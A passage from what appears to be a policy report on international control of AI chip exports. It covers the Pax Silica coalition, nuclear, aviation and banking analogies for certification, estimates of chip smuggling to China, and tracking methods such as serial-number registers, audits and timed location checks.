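The Trump administration has also built a voluntary coalition called Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched it on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain (Hudson Institute, 2026). KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but didn't sign. The signatories promised to keep the AI industry supplied and to respond together to unfair practices such as dumping.

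The coalition grew quickly to 22 signatories at the June 2026 summit, including the European Commission, Germany and the Netherlands (Jewish Insider, 2026, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*). The Dutch trade minister signed in the same week that his government was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

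On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it in full.

The signatories agree that they should protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. Sensitive technology includes goods, software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage" over the participants. This definition is much broader than dual-use, since a chip with no military application could qualify on economic grounds.

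The declaration also proposes five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and the security of AI systems. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials discussed what these groups could deliver over the following six months.

The Pax Silica declaration does not include a control list, a performance threshold, a duty to refuse anyone a licence, or any provision for inspections or penalties. A signatory could sell any chip to any buyer without breaching it. The partners do plan to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. If they then agree to require licences for the technologies on that list, Pax Silica would effectively become a supplier group.

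Two of the most important producers are missing from the declaration. Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory (TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026)). The Netherlands was due to sign the San Francisco text a week after the others, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, but by early December there were apparently no reports that any of them had signed.

| Producer | Main role in AI chips | Wassenaar | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
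|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design, some tools | Member | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Memory | Member | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Tools and materials | Member | Signed | Signed |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Member | Signed in June 2026 | No signature reported |
| Taiwan | Fabrication | Not a member | Has not signed | Has not signed |
| China | Chips for its own market | Not a member | Has not signed | Has not signed |

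Taiwan's absence probably matters less than it seems to, because TSMC already has to follow American rules and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in 2025. The Dutch absence is more serious while the Dutch and American governments disagree about ASML, because a joint list would have to settle the same issue.

### The cartel objection

Producer states can act quickly and withhold something buyers badly need. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their tool controls within a year of the first American ones, whereas Wassenaar can take about three years to add an item. The Dutch government can also stop a sale itself by refusing the licence, while an ITU board would have to order a government to stop it.

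Countries outside the group can see it as a cartel. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", VOA reports. Importing countries with no quarrel with the United States may also object that a few rich producers decide what they can buy. The declaration's reference to economic leverage will not reassure them, because it suggests that the signatories want to protect their commercial position as well as their security.

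An excluded country also has a strong reason to build substitutes. The Dutch government fears that the MATCH Act would speed up China's efforts to make its own tools (IO+). A Chinese chipmaker has little reason to try an unproven local machine if it can buy from ASML. If it can't buy from ASML, a local toolmaker gains a customer and learns from the mistakes in its early machines. Lewis adds that even chips a decade behind the best are good enough for modern weapons, so the substitutes don't have to be very good to defeat the military purpose of the restrictions.

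Defenders of the controls can reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone restricted AI chips. China started Project 909, for example, in the 1990s, when foreign companies were eager to sell it equipment. If China would pursue independence anyway, continued sales would give it better chips in the meantime. Replacing foreign equipment is also slow. Years after the Dutch and Japanese controls began, Chinese factories still depend on foreign immersion lithography machines.

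The comparison with a cartel is also unfair in one respect, because OPEC restricts oil sales so that its members earn more, whereas ASML would lose billions of euros under the MATCH Act. The Dutch government is fighting the bill partly for that reason.

The defenders' reply is convincing about whether China would try to build substitutes, but less convincing about how fast it would make progress. A state can want independence for thirty years and make little progress while its companies are free to buy better foreign products. The controls probably make China's chips worse now but its toolmakers stronger later. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter compared with the decade after.

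The best answer to the charge that such a group is a cartel is that importing countries can join it. Pax Silica's members already include Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, which don't make advanced AI chips (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). But membership does not guarantee them chips, because the San Francisco Declaration refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not oblige any producer to sell to a signatory.

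## Granting access in return for inspection or certification

Producer states could sell advanced chips only to countries that let outsiders check how they handle the chips. This would offer importers something more definite than membership of Pax Silica, because they would know what they had to do to get chips. Producers would also learn what happened to the chips after the sale.

The United States came close to this with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), approved companies running the most advanced American models in middle-tier countries would have had to meet extensive security requirements from 2026. American officials would have judged whether they complied, but importers might prefer an international body to do that. Such a body could use either of two well-tested methods. It could send inspectors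 to the sites, as happens with nuclear material, or certify that a country's own regulator does the job properly, as happens in aviation.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants since soon after it was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and allow the IAEA to check their nuclear material. IAEA (2014), a policy document, describes the core of these checks, known as safeguards, as keeping accounts of the material and verifying them on site.

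The method resembles stocktaking in a shop. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It receives 250 kilograms and ships out 300, so its closing stock should be:

400 + 250 − 300 = 350 kilograms

If inspectors measure only 340 kilograms, ten are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may be slightly off.

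The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone would need to make one bomb. For uranium-235, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) quotes figures of 25 kilograms if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 if it is not. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms. These amounts allow for losses in processing, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, considers them far too high. According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group wanted the IAEA to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight.

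Inspectors also have to notice missing material soon enough. Under IAEA definitions, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors therefore aim to check separated plutonium about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year.

This accounting has limits. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has taken any. The accounts also cover only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while the IAEA found nothing wrong with its declared material. The IAEA has since gained wider access in most countries, and its inspectors can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles left by past enrichment.

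### Counting chips instead of uranium

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium, because they don't get stuck in pipes and each can carry a serial number. An inspector doesn't even need to see them all. Suppose a data centre should hold 100,000 chips but 2,000 of them, or 2%, have gone. The inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 150 are there is:

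0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

This small sample has a 95% chance of revealing the loss. If only 758 chips were missing (the number of H100s at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply), the inspector would need to check about 400 for the same chance. The inspector would also have to test the chips, since an operator could put an old serial number on a dummy.

Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes random audits of this kind. He reasons that a data centre for training leading models needs so many chips that auditors could miss most of them and still catch a diversion.

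It is harder to decide what a significant quantity of chips would be. A chip goes on supplying computing for as long as it runs, so a few chips can eventually do the work of many. DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, gives a sense of the scale:

| Chips diverted | Time needed for 2.8 million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 758 | 154 days |
| 2,048 | 57 days |
| 10,000 | 12 days |
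| 100,000 | 28 hours |

These times assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips, which it never quite does. Even so, yearly inspections could miss every case in the table, and monthly inspections could miss the last two.

An operator could break the rules without moving any chips, by running a forbidden job overnight on chips in their declared location. An inspector who counted them the next morning would find none missing. Weapons-grade uranium is physically different from ordinary reactor fuel, so an inspector can learn a good deal about its possible uses by measuring it. But a chip is physically the same whatever it computes, gives off no radiation, and leaves no trace of its work in the room where it ran. Inspectors would therefore need a technical way to check what the chips had been doing, as well as where they were.

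The IAEA's agreements cover diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove that missing uranium went into a bomb. A chip treaty could likewise treat undeclared removal as a breach, however the chips were used afterwards.

### Chips that nobody declares

Secret sites would be a bigger problem than missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where enforcement of an AI agreement would fail first. It cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

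Inspectors may know who owns the chips without knowing which building they are in. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips, though it wasn't designed to find smaller sites. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, largely because of its cooling equipment, but smaller ones begin to look like any other building. If better software lets developers build a dangerous model with fewer chips, inspectors will have to search for smaller sites, which could be in many more buildings.

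Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips, because so few factories make them. If officials followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, inspectors would have to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement began. This seems right as far as the technology goes. (They deliberately leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and the producers would have to let outsiders watch some of the most secretive factories in the world.)

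Hidden chips also lose their value much faster than hidden uranium. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier has to buy new chips every few years. If a regime missed a million chips at the start, the risk that they would be used for leading models would fall each year. They would still be a concern for anything older chips can do, particularly as software improves.

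### Making sales depend on safeguards

The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it has no nuclear supplies of its own to withhold, so that pressure has to come from supplier countries. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also required buyers outside the five nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the purchase.

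Belfield wants to reproduce this pairing for AI. An International AI Agency would write the safeguards and monitor them, while a separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. He points out that chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods, which would leave a refused buyer with fewer alternatives. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

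The nuclear precedent also shows that suppliers can make exceptions. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has tested nuclear weapons, so it could not meet the group's condition. The United States wanted India as a partner and persuaded the group to exempt it in 2008. In return, India put its civilian reactors under safeguards, but it kept its weapons programme outside them. A chip regime would face similar pressure to exempt rich buyers. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their purchases.

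Nuclear safeguards are unequal too. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and only at selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. If the United States and China had the same privilege for AI, the regime would inspect everyone except the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. Without it, they would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold their most valuable technology. The American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies would have at least as much to lose.

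Agreeing on inspection rules would also take time. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded. Most of the chips on sale at the start of a similarly long negotiation would be obsolete before it ended.

### Certifying the regulator, as in aviation

International aviation avoids some of these difficulties by having each country inspect its own airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards and audits whether a country has suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, so the consequences of a poor audit depend on other governments.

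*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how countries use national rules to enforce the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). China recognises a foreign aircraft's certificates and its crew's licences if the country that issued them has requirements at least as strict as ICAO's. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can restrict airlines from those that don't.

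This happened to Mexico in May 2021, when the FAA decided that the country's aviation authority did not meet the required standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any until September 2023. Although the finding was about the regulator, even airlines with good safety records lost business, which gave them a reason to press their government for improvements.

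Helping countries pass audits can be as important as punishing those that fail. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train people there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Many countries that want AI chips have no officials who could inspect a data centre, and they would need similar help to pass an audit.

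However, governments will probably be less willing to act on a bad audit for chips than for aviation. When the United States restricts an unsafe airline, it protects people in its own airports and skies, and its own airlines may even gain passengers. When it withholds chips from a country with weak controls, an American company loses the sale, while the reduction in risk is spread over the whole world.

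### What a place on the money-laundering list costs

Banking has a system closer to what chips would need, because banks lose customers when they apply it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members assess one another's laws and test whether those laws achieve 11 defined outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they work through an agreed plan. The FATF calls for stronger measures against countries on a much shorter "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea.

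The FATF has no treaty and does not ask banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries. Many banks still avoid those countries or check payments from them more closely, because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper called *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the cost. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used a machine-learning technique to choose which of many other influences on investment to hold constant. Grey-listing was associated with a fall in capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP on average. They also estimated each type of inflow separately:

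| Inflow | Average fall, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0% |
| Shares and bonds | 2.9% |
| Other investment, such as bank loans | 3.6% |

These effects are probably too large to take at face value. A country usually goes on the list when its institutions are already in trouble, and investors may be leaving for reasons that no control variable captures. The United Arab Emirates, which was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024, attracted record foreign direct investment in both 2022 and 2023. So the list seems to do much more harm to countries that investors can easily do without than to countries they are eager to enter.

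If that pattern carried over to chips, the threat of losing certification would work best on small importers. It might have little effect on a Gulf state that planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, because its suppliers would look for a way to keep the business.

Chip suppliers would have one advantage over the FATF, because a handful of export licensing offices could block most exports of advanced chips, whereas thousands of banks decide separately how to treat a country the FATF has listed.

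### Who would do what in the AI proposals

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would apply the approach used in aviation and banking to civilian AI. It would certify whole countries, leaving their regulators to deal with individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to license the training of AI models above a certain size, the companies that train them, and data centres above a certain capacity.

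They suggest limits of 1,000 advanced chips for data centres and 10^24 operations for models. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that many operations. They expect the model limit to change as software improves. A licensed data centre would have to account for its chips and refuse computing to unlicensed AI companies. A small country that couldn't do this monitoring could ask the organisation to do it.

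Member states would then ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. The import ban looks weaker than the chip ban because, as the proposal acknowledges, software crosses borders more easily than hardware.

The proposal's cleverest feature is that a country could lose its own certificate if it failed to apply these bans. Most agreements rely on members choosing to punish an offender, and each member hopes that another will do it. Under this proposal, punishment would be the default, and members would have to coordinate to avoid it. But someone would still have to be willing to decertify the United States if it kept selling to a barred country. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the arrangement.

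*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a more explicit exchange. Most countries willing to regulate their own advanced AI could join the United States and its allies and share in the benefits. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share peaceful nuclear technology.

A central organisation would publish standards negotiated by its members, who would write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful states would also use their intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

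The benefits might include cash, cheap access to AI models, or dedicated computing capacity. O'Keefe warns that a country could collect them and then leave, keeping any chips it had received. Remote access would reduce this risk because the supplier could switch it off, but a country that wanted its own data centres might regard it as a poor substitute.

Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their Pause Button for a more drastic purpose, to stop training runs above a set amount of computing. A Global AI Oversight Council, convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN, would decide which chips to control, sort buyers into classes and set how many chips each class could receive. National export control agencies would grant or refuse licences, and national or international inspectors would compare companies' records with factory output, customs documents and the chips in data centres. The Council would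 therefore have far more say over individual buyers than Trager's organisation, and governments would probably be slower to accept it.

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Who withholds chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International AI Organization, with national regulators | The organisation checks countries; countries check companies | Member states |
| O'Keefe | Member states, through a central organisation | The organisation's experts and other members | Member states |
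| Belfield | International AI Agency | The agency, alongside national regulators | Exporting states in the Secure Chips Agreement |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Global AI Oversight Council | National or international inspectors | National export control agencies |

Governments withhold the chips in every proposal in the table. The proposals differ more over who inspects. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to examine the leading AI companies, because international inspectors might carry the companies' secrets abroad. But a government may go easy on its own companies. Hans Blix, when he led the IAEA, compared its work to a lift inspection, which would be less convincing if the building's owner did it.

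Research in 2026 has concentrated on the technical side of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations, but only three included export controls on AI chips. With a register, governments would learn that chips had gone missing, but they would still need to decide how to respond.

The ITU's lack of sanctions would matter less under certification, since ICAO also relies on national governments for enforcement. But the ITU would have to hire auditors, and chip-producing states might not trust a body in which every member has an equal vote. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation they propose should belong to the UN, because the major powers disagree more about AI than about aviation. They suggest copying the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced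 in nuclear technology.

### An application for 100,000 chips

Suppose Chile wants 100,000 H100s for a new data centre. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips would cost about $2.5 billion and draw 70 megawatts, which would make the site large but far from the largest.

Chile first applies to the certifying body. Auditors spend several months checking that Chilean law requires a licence for a data centre of this size, that operators must identify their customers, and that the regulator has engineers who can carry out inspections. They find that the regulator has never checked a chip's serial number against a register. Chile borrows two specialists from South Korea, fixes the problem and gets its certificate.

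The data centre's owner then orders the chips, and Nvidia applies for a US export licence. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary for a licence but not sufficient, so the US government could still refuse. In this case it grants the licence on condition that the chips arrive in four shipments of 25,000, with an inspection after each.

The first inspection goes well. After the second shipment, inspectors choose 400 of the 50,000 chips at random and can't find six. That is 1.5% of the sample, which suggests about 750 chips are missing from the site, though the true number could easily be as low as 300 or as high as 1,600.

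Chips may be missing from a data centre for an innocent reason, such as repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would have about 450 such faults in the same period. Not every fault requires sending a chip away, but a busy data centre will always have some out for repair.

The inspectors therefore order a full count, which finds 800 chips missing. The owner has repair records for 200 of them. The other 600, worth about $15 million when new, went to a dealer that has since closed. The certifying body gives Chile 90 days to trace them and penalise whoever was responsible. The regulator fines the owner but can't find the chips, and the auditors conclude that the regulator had ignored earlier warnings. The body suspends Chile's certificate.

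The suspension does not block any shipments until the United States acts on it. If the Commerce Department blocks the remaining shipments, Chile loses access to 50,000 chips with a list price of $1.25 billion, more than eighty times the value of those that disappeared. The prospect of that loss should be enough to make a government police its data centres for dishonest dealers. It might not deter a government from diverting chips itself for a weapons programme, because that government would be weighing the loss against a military gain.

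Chile also keeps the 49,200 chips still on the site. If the inspectors had discovered the loss after the fourth shipment, there would have been no deliveries left to block, and the United States could only have threatened to withhold the next generation of chips. That threat would matter to a company trying to stay at the frontier, but much less to a buyer content with the chips it had. Smaller shipments would preserve more leverage but would delay honest buyers.

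Chile might also turn to Huawei, though in 2026 Huawei's chips would be a poor replacement for 50,000 H100s. The threat of losing certification will weaken if China produces more chips and stays outside the scheme.

The supplier can also make the arrangement fail. The United States might want Chilean copper badly enough to resume chip shipments while Chile's certificate was still suspended, and other importers would conclude that they could ignore the auditors too. Or it might refuse to supply more chips even after Chile had corrected every fault, in which case few countries would see any point in letting inspectors in. Producer states could guard against both by writing the certificate into their export laws, as China has written ICAO's standards into its aviation law. Those laws would require them to approve a sale to a certified country unless they could show a specific security reason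 not to, and to refuse a sale to a country that had lost its certificate.

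## Tracking chips and setting standards for doing so

Governments do not know how many of the AI chips sold since 2022 have reached prohibited buyers. The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

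### How anyone can estimate smuggling

Epoch AI combined two methods to make the estimate. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The analysts lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Their central assumption is that about a quarter of all smuggling has been discovered.

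The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. With 100,000 known smuggled chips, the total is 400,000 if investigators have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, a million if they have found a tenth, and 125,000 if they have found 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each probably sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). Its central estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations.

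Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with these. A working paper described in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), a release from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the number smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from them, so the three estimates do little to confirm one another.

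Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest smuggling case so far, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000. Some of those servers may have held no AI chips, and Malaysia is only one route, so the gap is consistent with the estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

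Smaller purchases can matter too, because a weapons laboratory might not need enough chips to train a leading model. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a leading model, but most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

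### The cases of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI computing. According to their joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The statement also reports that 17 defendants have been charged in six other or related chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

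El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal* reports that Megaspeed says it has obeyed all laws. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, as a witness, not a target, and that the investigations may end without charges.

The government acted partly to answer its critics. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Commerce's remote-access rule, announced the day before the statement, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

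Investigators can lack direct records of where chips have gone, as the case of Megaspeed illustrates. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 50,000. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over mobile networks, notes that in several recent prosecutions investigators had to reconstruct the chips' movements from shipping and payment records months or years later.

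### A register of serial numbers

A register would give each AI chip a number at the factory and record every owner and address until the chip was scrapped. It would show who is responsible for a chip and where it should be, but not whether it is there. Anyone comparing a register with Megaspeed's inventory would have noticed the discrepancy between the two.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that US government records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many it still holds. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Many chips also pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers. If a reseller diverts chips, the original seller is generally liable only if it knew.

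Ansari's April 2026 review rates a chip register as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. Officials could number new chips at the few factories that make them, but would depend on owners to declare existing ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. They worry that a state could train a model across several clusters of about 5,000 chips and hide each cluster. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt every year. Over five years that comes to:

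1.6^5 ≈ 10.5

If the same computing took a tenth of the power, a site that needs 10 megawatts today, about the smallest that satellites find reliably, would need only 1 megawatt. A chip register would not lose its value in this way, because every chip has its own entry, however few a dangerous project requires. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point in their July 2026 review.

Neither review estimates what a register would cost. A database of 20 million chips is small by a bank's standards, so most of the expense would probably come from getting resellers in dozens of countries to report sales and checking their reports. Ansari also repeats a warning that an oppressive government could misuse a register to find out who has computing power.

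### Audits of data centres

Inspectors have to compare the register with the chips on the racks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company first submit its licence, serial numbers and a building plan, and that inspectors then check a random sample. Inspectors should also confirm that the machines work, because US prosecutors allege that defendants in a case involving the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

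An audit proves that the chips were present on the day of the visit. Ansari rates audits as ready to use now, and Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly effective but the most intrusive of the ten checks they compare. A guided video tour costs less, but they consider it less reliable because someone could stage or fake the footage. A more unusual option is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back specific chips chosen at random. An owner who still has them loses little beyond computing time.

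Staff are the main cost. CNAS (2025) found that the US enforcement budget for export controls had fallen in real terms while officials took on many more duties. The administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would close the gap. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, though nobody has yet set up a scheme to do so.

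### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in glass fibre. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the greatest possible distance is:

5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 1,000 kilometres

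The real distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and the equipment takes time to respond. (A signal that travelled part of the way by radio could go faster than in fibre. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres.)

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal in fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would reveal little, because much of southern China is within 1,000 kilometres of Hanoi. The Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away, so the chip would have to reply in less than about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was outside China. Inspectors would need servers close to the data centres they were checking, or several servers with overlapping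 ranges.

The answer also has to come from the right chip, so the server sends a new random number each time, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. As long as the key stays secret, no other machine can produce that signature.

A fast response is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean the network is busy. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship doesn't respond at all. Rules based on response times would have to say how long a chip may go without responding before someone goes to look for it. They would also need a separate check for rented chips, because a chip in Malaysia responds the same way whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

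Ansari cites a 2024 study in which Brass and Aarne expected a network of several dozen servers to cost less than $1 million over several years, about the price of 40 H100s. That figure presumably leaves out the investigators who would follow up on suspicious results, but this is still the cheapest continuous check available. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, partly because the H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be working in about a year. They rate it highly effective and much less intrusive than an inspection, since nobody has to enter the building.

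Nvidia has begun to do something similar. Around the start of December 2026, it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

### Functions built into the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could show more than a chip's location. With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its identity and the software it has loaded, which an outsider can check. The H100 can already do this, because cloud customers wanted assurance that nobody had tampered with the machines they rented. But according to the 2024 and 2025 sources that Ansari relies on, this protection did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as training a large model.

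A meter would count the operations a chip performs, so inspectors could tell whether its owner had exceeded a limit. Chips already contain counters that engineers use to find faults, but Ansari considers them too weak to rely on if an owner wants to cheat. A stronger design puts a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

Petrie has proposed a different design, with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Each would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take:

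10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

The blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each would disable part of the chip unless the owner regularly renewed a digital licence. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attack. In a milder scheme, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1% of its normal speed.

Nobody has built and tested a meter or licence of this kind for treaty use. That may be why only four of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-chip verification, while seven include on-site inspectors.

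Ansari argues that these mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. Good ordinary security should stop most companies, and although a government laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, it would have to repeat the work on thousands. He therefore wants designs in which tampering leaves evidence, like the seals used in nuclear inspections. He worries more about a secret flaw added during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

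| Check | What it proves | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term | No estimate in either review |
| On-site audit | The chips were there on that day | Available now | High, mostly staff |
| Timed reply | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Near-term | Under $1 million for the servers |
| Attestation | Which chip it is and what software it loaded | Partly available | Unknown for large clusters |
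| Meter or licence | How much the chip has computed, or that it has permission to run | Needs research | Under 1% of the chip's area in one design; development extra |

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

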